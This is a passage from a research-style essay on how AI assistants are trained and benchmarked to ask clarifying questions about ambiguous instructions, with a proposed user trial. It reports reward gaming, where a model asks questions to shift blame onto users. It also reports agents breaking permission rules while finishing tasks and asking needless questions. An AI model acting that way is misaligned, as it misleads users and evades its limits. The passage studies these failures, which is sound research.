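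The model might also learn to ask questions to shift responsibility to the user. This would happen if the trainer scored the result against the user's answer instead of the intended reading. A confusing question would then score as well as a clear one, since the model could earn full marks by following whatever the user said. Human raters could create the same incentive by excusing mistakes the user had approved. Under the proposed reward, the model loses 2 points when the user's wrong answer leads to the wrong result, so it has a reason to ask clearly and to doubt a surprising reply. Training should also include questions the model can settle itself, such as whether Sam works for the company when Sam is in the staff directory. Asking the user about Sam should be scored the same as asking about a clear request.

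Another weakness is that the training setup covers only two readings. If the model asks about a meeting with a contractor because "outside the company" might include contractors, both filters may give the same result, and the software would then treat a good question as a wasted one. People would have to review some of the rejected questions and add any sensible new readings to the training data.

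The hardest problem may be that the habit of asking doesn't carry over to tasks where nothing can be run. Li and colleagues tested the model they had trained on financial reports on two sets of general knowledge questions. It asked about only 5.6% of the questions in one set and 9.4% in the other, NQ Open, which they regard as appropriate restraint. But Zhang and colleagues report that annotators found about 56% of the questions in NQ Open ambiguous. The model apparently missed most of these, even though it had learned to ask about most ambiguous questions on financial reports.

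A model trained on calendars and code may likewise keep guessing when a landlord asks for a friendlier letter. Training on letters would require a substitute for the final check. The letter the landlord eventually sent could serve as the right answer, and CIGAsk's gain would measure how much the landlord's reply raised the probability of that letter. But a letter has many features, so a reply about tone might produce as large a gain as one about giving the tenant more time to pay.

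## Measuring whether a model does it well

Suppose an assistant keeps Tuesday's meeting and cancels the six client calls, as the user wanted. Checking only the calendar afterwards won't show whether the assistant noticed both readings, asked about Tuesday and followed the answer, or missed the second reading and happened to act on the right one.

### Four things to measure

| Measurement | On the calendar | What a good score can hide |
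|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Does the assistant ask when the readings differ, and only then? | It may ask about Monday's client call, where both readings agree |
| Separating | Do the readings give different results for the meeting it shows? | The user may find the meeting hard to judge |
| Answer | Does the user's reply match what they want? | The assistant may apply the reply wrongly |
| Result | Does the assistant cancel the right meetings? | It may have been lucky |

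Two assistants can get the same share of results right even if only one of them checks its instructions, as an invented example shows. The first assistant never asks and always guesses. The second notices the ambiguity 60% of the time and shows the user a case, and 90% of these cases separate the two readings. Users answer those correctly 90% of the time. When the second assistant misses the ambiguity or its case doesn't separate the readings, it guesses as accurately as the first. If guesses are right 70% of the time, the first assistant gets 70% of results right and the second gets 81%. If the expected reading is so obvious that guesses are right 90% of the time, both get 90%.

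*EgoUseBench* (2026) tests agents that use websites while receiving images from the user's point of view. On 28 tasks that called for clarification, four models picked the right item in 78 of 112 runs. In 69 of those 78, at least two items still fitted the request when the agent chose. The agent had received a clarifying answer in only three.

The number of questions a model asks doesn't show how well it checks its instructions, because many questions are about the wrong thing. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), agents work for simulated users who leave some requirements unstated. Only 24% of the agents' 609 questions were about an omitted requirement, while 53% were about one the user had already stated. Some questions about stated requirements may have been reasonable, since some users had asked to review actions first. On information tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus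 5.5 in 11.8%, and no other model asked in more than 5%. When agents did ask about an omitted requirement on these tasks, they met it in only 10 of 33 cases.

An agent can also finish a task while breaking its rules. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on versions of 48 tasks with unclear or missing information. When the missing information concerned what the agent was allowed to do, the completion rate was only 2.1 points lower than with full instructions, but the share of runs that respected the rules fell by 73 points. When the goal was unclear, completion fell by 57.2 points, partly because some agents stopped to ask sensible questions, got no reply from the test, and were scored as not finishing.

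### What current benchmarks cover

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClarifyCodeBench*, deleted information from 419 programming problems. For each gap, annotators wrote the question an assistant should ask and its answer. This is the benchmark on which CONTRA was the most successful method, and those tests added 80 complete problems to catch needless questions. Besides precision and recall, it has a *turn-discounted key question rate*, which rewards asking the listed questions early:

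rate = Σ hᵢ / log₂(i + 1) ÷ the highest sum possible.

Here hᵢ is 1 if the i-th question matches a listed question that the assistant hasn't already asked, and 0 otherwise. If a problem has two listed questions and the assistant asks a useless one before asking both, it scores (0.63 + 0.5) / (1 + 0.63) = 0.69. But if it asks one of the two and then stops, it scores 1, because the formula compares its score with the best possible score for a single question. The rate should therefore be reported alongside recall.

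DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.30, the highest of the older models that Fang and colleagues tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored lower than GPT-4o (0.12 against 0.22) but solved more of the incomplete problems (38.2% against 27.2%). Claude apparently made up for asking less by being better at programming or guessing. When Fang and colleagues later tested CONTRA, newer models without its help did little better. With low reasoning effort, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.34, Grok 4.5 scored 0.17 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.16.

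In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) made three ambiguous versions of each of 750 programming problems. One omits the goal, one omits technical requirements and one replaces a precise term with a vague one. The benchmark measures how many of the missing points an agent asks about and how many turns it needs. Of eleven older agents, GPT-5-Coder did best at recovering missing requirements, finding 95% of them in an average of 1.5 turns.

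Claude Sonnet 4.5 covered 85% of the key points in its first reply on ClarEval, despite its low score on ClarifyCodeBench. Although the two measures aren't directly comparable, the gap is probably because models are expected to reply with questions on ClarEval but can write code instead on ClarifyCodeBench. A model may be able to find the right question and still rarely ask it. ClarEval also has no fully specified problems, so it can't measure how often a model asks unnecessary questions.

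Other benchmarks do penalise needless questions. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) combines the share of an agent's questions that are necessary with the share of missing details it asks about. *iPrefBench* (2026) gives phone agents a history of the user's behaviour, so a question is unnecessary if the history answers it. No agent tested on iPrefBench asked for more than 44.3% of the details that only the user could supply, and 60% to 77% of the questions were necessary. With a separate clarification step, agents asked for more of these details and completed more tasks, but more of their questions were unnecessary.

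For longer work, Pu, Lee and colleagues (*LHAW*, 2026) removed one or two pieces of information from office tasks, code repairs and tasks that use software tools. They ran agents on the altered tasks to find out which gaps mattered, and kept 285 versions. A gap is "outcome-critical" if agents always fail, "divergent" if results vary and "benign" if agents reliably succeed. Questions about benign gaps are a sign of over-asking.

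On the tool tasks, GPT-5.2 asked a simulated user in 97% of attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 73%, but being able to ask raised each model's success rate by 32 points. On code repairs, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%, while Claude asked in 11% and gained nothing. Claude asked 266 questions in 300 attempts when told in the prompt that the user was waiting to help, and 124 when told that the user was very busy. These models are no longer current.

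LHAW tests only requests from which details have been deleted. It leaves out requests with several complete readings, such as the calendar instruction, whose ambiguity may be harder to notice. Pu and colleagues observed that vague phrases such as "the file" often led agents to make confident wrong assumptions, whereas deleting the detail could make the gap easier to recognise.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores an agent's understanding separately from the software it writes. The 100 tasks come from real freelance jobs, each worth at least $4,000. The agent questions a simulated client until it is ready to start. One copy of the agent then writes the software, while another answers roughly five questions about what the client wants. Keeping the copies apart prevents those questions from giving hints to the copy writing the software.

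| Model | Tasks that passed every test | Score for understanding |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 87.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 84.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 78.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 71.8% |

One failed requirement fails the whole task, so the gap between the columns overstates how much more the models understood than they could build. GPT-6 Astra's software, for example, met 88.5% of the individual requirements. Still, across the nine models tested, 6% to 8% of requirements had a correct explanation but failing code, and 2% to 6% had an incorrect explanation but working code. In one task, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly explained that malformed data should cause an error, then wrote a program that converted the data into an empty list and carried on.

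A high score for understanding doesn't prove that a model asked good questions, either. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 41.4% without talking to the client at all, because the project files reveal some requirements. By the end of a typical conversation, the client had fully explained only 34% to 54% of the initially hidden requirements, depending on the model. The prompt also told agents to clarify important details, so SWE-Clar provides little evidence of whether they would have asked on their own.

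In *SWE-RPG*, Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) instead look for the stage at which an agent goes wrong when it changes existing software. In 24.5% to 46.0% of runs, depending on the agent and model, the main problem was that the agent failed to work out unstated requirements. This is evidence that noticing such requirements matters, but the agents had to find them in the code and had no user to ask.

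### Model judges and simulated users

These benchmarks score questions asked in words, so a judge has to decide whether each question is about the right point. ClarifyCodeBench uses GPT-4o as the judge. On a sample, its verdicts agreed well with people's, with a kappa of 0.89 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was lower in *SCICONVBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of requests in computational science, where two model judges had kappas of 0.64 and 0.70 with people on one of the main measures and 0.47 on another.

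Even a perfect judge would only match questions to a list. If an assistant asks a sensible question that isn't on ClarifyCodeBench's list, the assistant gets the reply that there is no ambiguity on that point. That reply may be false, and it may discourage the assistant from asking anything else.

Simulated users make mistakes too. In SWE-Clar, a second model checked the simulated client's 4,418 replies and sent 561 back for revision. About 300 of those 561 were wrong, and about 60 replies were wrong after revision. Without the check, some agents would have failed because they believed the client's wrong replies.

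More often, simulated users are too helpful, as they are in training, so the benchmark assumes good answers instead of measuring them. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* reports that they also give too much information at the start and rate conversations more favourably than people do. Seshadri and colleagues found that tests with simulated users overestimated agents on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated them on hard ones, so subtracting a fixed amount from every score wouldn't correct the error.

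### Scoring by running two programs

Software can check a separating case without a judge by running two reference programs on it, one for each reading, as in Mitsui's 40 tasks. The assistant gets credit only if their results differ. The benchmark runs the assistant's finished program on another input where the references differ to find out which reading the program follows. In a study with assigned goals, the benchmark could also compare the person's answer with the intended program's result.

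This method catches mistakes that a model judge can miss. For example, a judge might accept the earlier input [3, 1, 2] as a way to ask whether a function may reorder its list, even though both programs return the same number for it.

Ordinary tests are less suitable because they either treat one reading as correct or miss the difference. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang et al., 2026) describes a programming task in which users can send output to a destination such as "csv-stream:/tmp/out.csv". The instructions don't specify what to do if the file name itself contains a colon. The benchmark's own solution handles this case, but none of its tests checks it, so programs that follow either reading pass.

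With two references, an evaluator can also choose the intended reading at random for each run. A model that always guesses would then be right half the time on average, however obvious one reading seems. It also couldn't benefit from having seen the original problem in training, a risk Fang and colleagues acknowledge for ClarifyCodeBench.

The reference programs can be wrong. Mitsui includes inputs on which the two programs should agree, but three or four such inputs can't prove that the programs differ only where intended. In eight of the original tasks, programs that models wrote without guidance matched neither reference. Mitsui repaired five of the tasks and removed three in which the references had missed a natural reading. A benchmark should therefore record when a program matches neither reference, and someone should review those programs.

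### A trial with people's own tasks

Running programs can show that two readings diverge on a case, but only an experiment with people can show that the case helps anyone. The existing experiments mostly gave participants someone else's goal and compared seeing cases with reading code.

In a better trial, people would bring their own calendars, inboxes or spreadsheets and write an instruction they want an assistant to follow for at least a week. One model would look for two readings of the instruction and a case in the person's data where they differ. If it found such a case, the software would randomly assign the person to one of four conditions: the assistant silently guesses the more likely reading, asks an open question, describes both readings and asks the person to choose, or shows the person the case where they differ.

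The model finds the ambiguity before the assignment to conditions, so no condition benefits from better detection. Every question should also let the person reply in their own words, and the same model should act on the reply.

The main outcome would be whether the assistant's first result needed any correction. Participants would check the result and correct any mistakes before the assistant does anything that can't be undone. A week later, they would review it again, including cases they hadn't been shown earlier. The second review is essential because Zheng and colleagues found that people check a recommendation less carefully after answering questions. If the trial counted only the first day's corrections, a question that made people careless would seem to have prevented mistakes. The review should also look the same in every condition, so that nobody gets extra help finding errors.

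The time measured should include answering questions, checking the work and repairing mistakes. The survey in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* already has suitable items for measuring annoyance. They cover the number of questions, the effort of answering them and whether people would use the assistant again.

The most important comparison is between the separating case and the described choice, since both tell the person that there are two possibilities. Suppose 60% of results are right after a described choice and 75% after a separating case. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, the trial needs about 152 people per condition, or 608 in total. It would have to enroll more than that, because some people won't return after a week.

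That number covers a single comparison, which the researchers should choose in advance. Testing the separating case against all three alternatives, with a standard correction for multiple comparisons, would take about 203 people per condition. If the true rates were 75% and 80%, a single comparison would take about 1,100 per condition.

Participants should also give the assistant a clear instruction, so that the trial can measure how often the model asks needless questions. Reviewers who don't know the model's verdict could select the clear instructions by checking each one against the person's data. If the model asked about 5% of 608 clear instructions, the margin of error would be about two percentage points. Even that rate could matter in ordinary use: if one instruction in ten is ambiguous, 1,000 instructions would produce 45 needless questions and at most 100 useful ones. The trial should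 also compare how annoying a needless question is when it asks about a real meeting and when it offers a choice between two rules, since the first may be quicker to dismiss.

The random comparison would include only ambiguities that the model had found. To estimate how many it misses, the researchers should also follow up on a sample of the other instructions. If someone discovers a week later that the model cancelled the wrong meeting without asking, the researchers can check whether it overlooked a second reading or carried out a clear instruction incorrectly.
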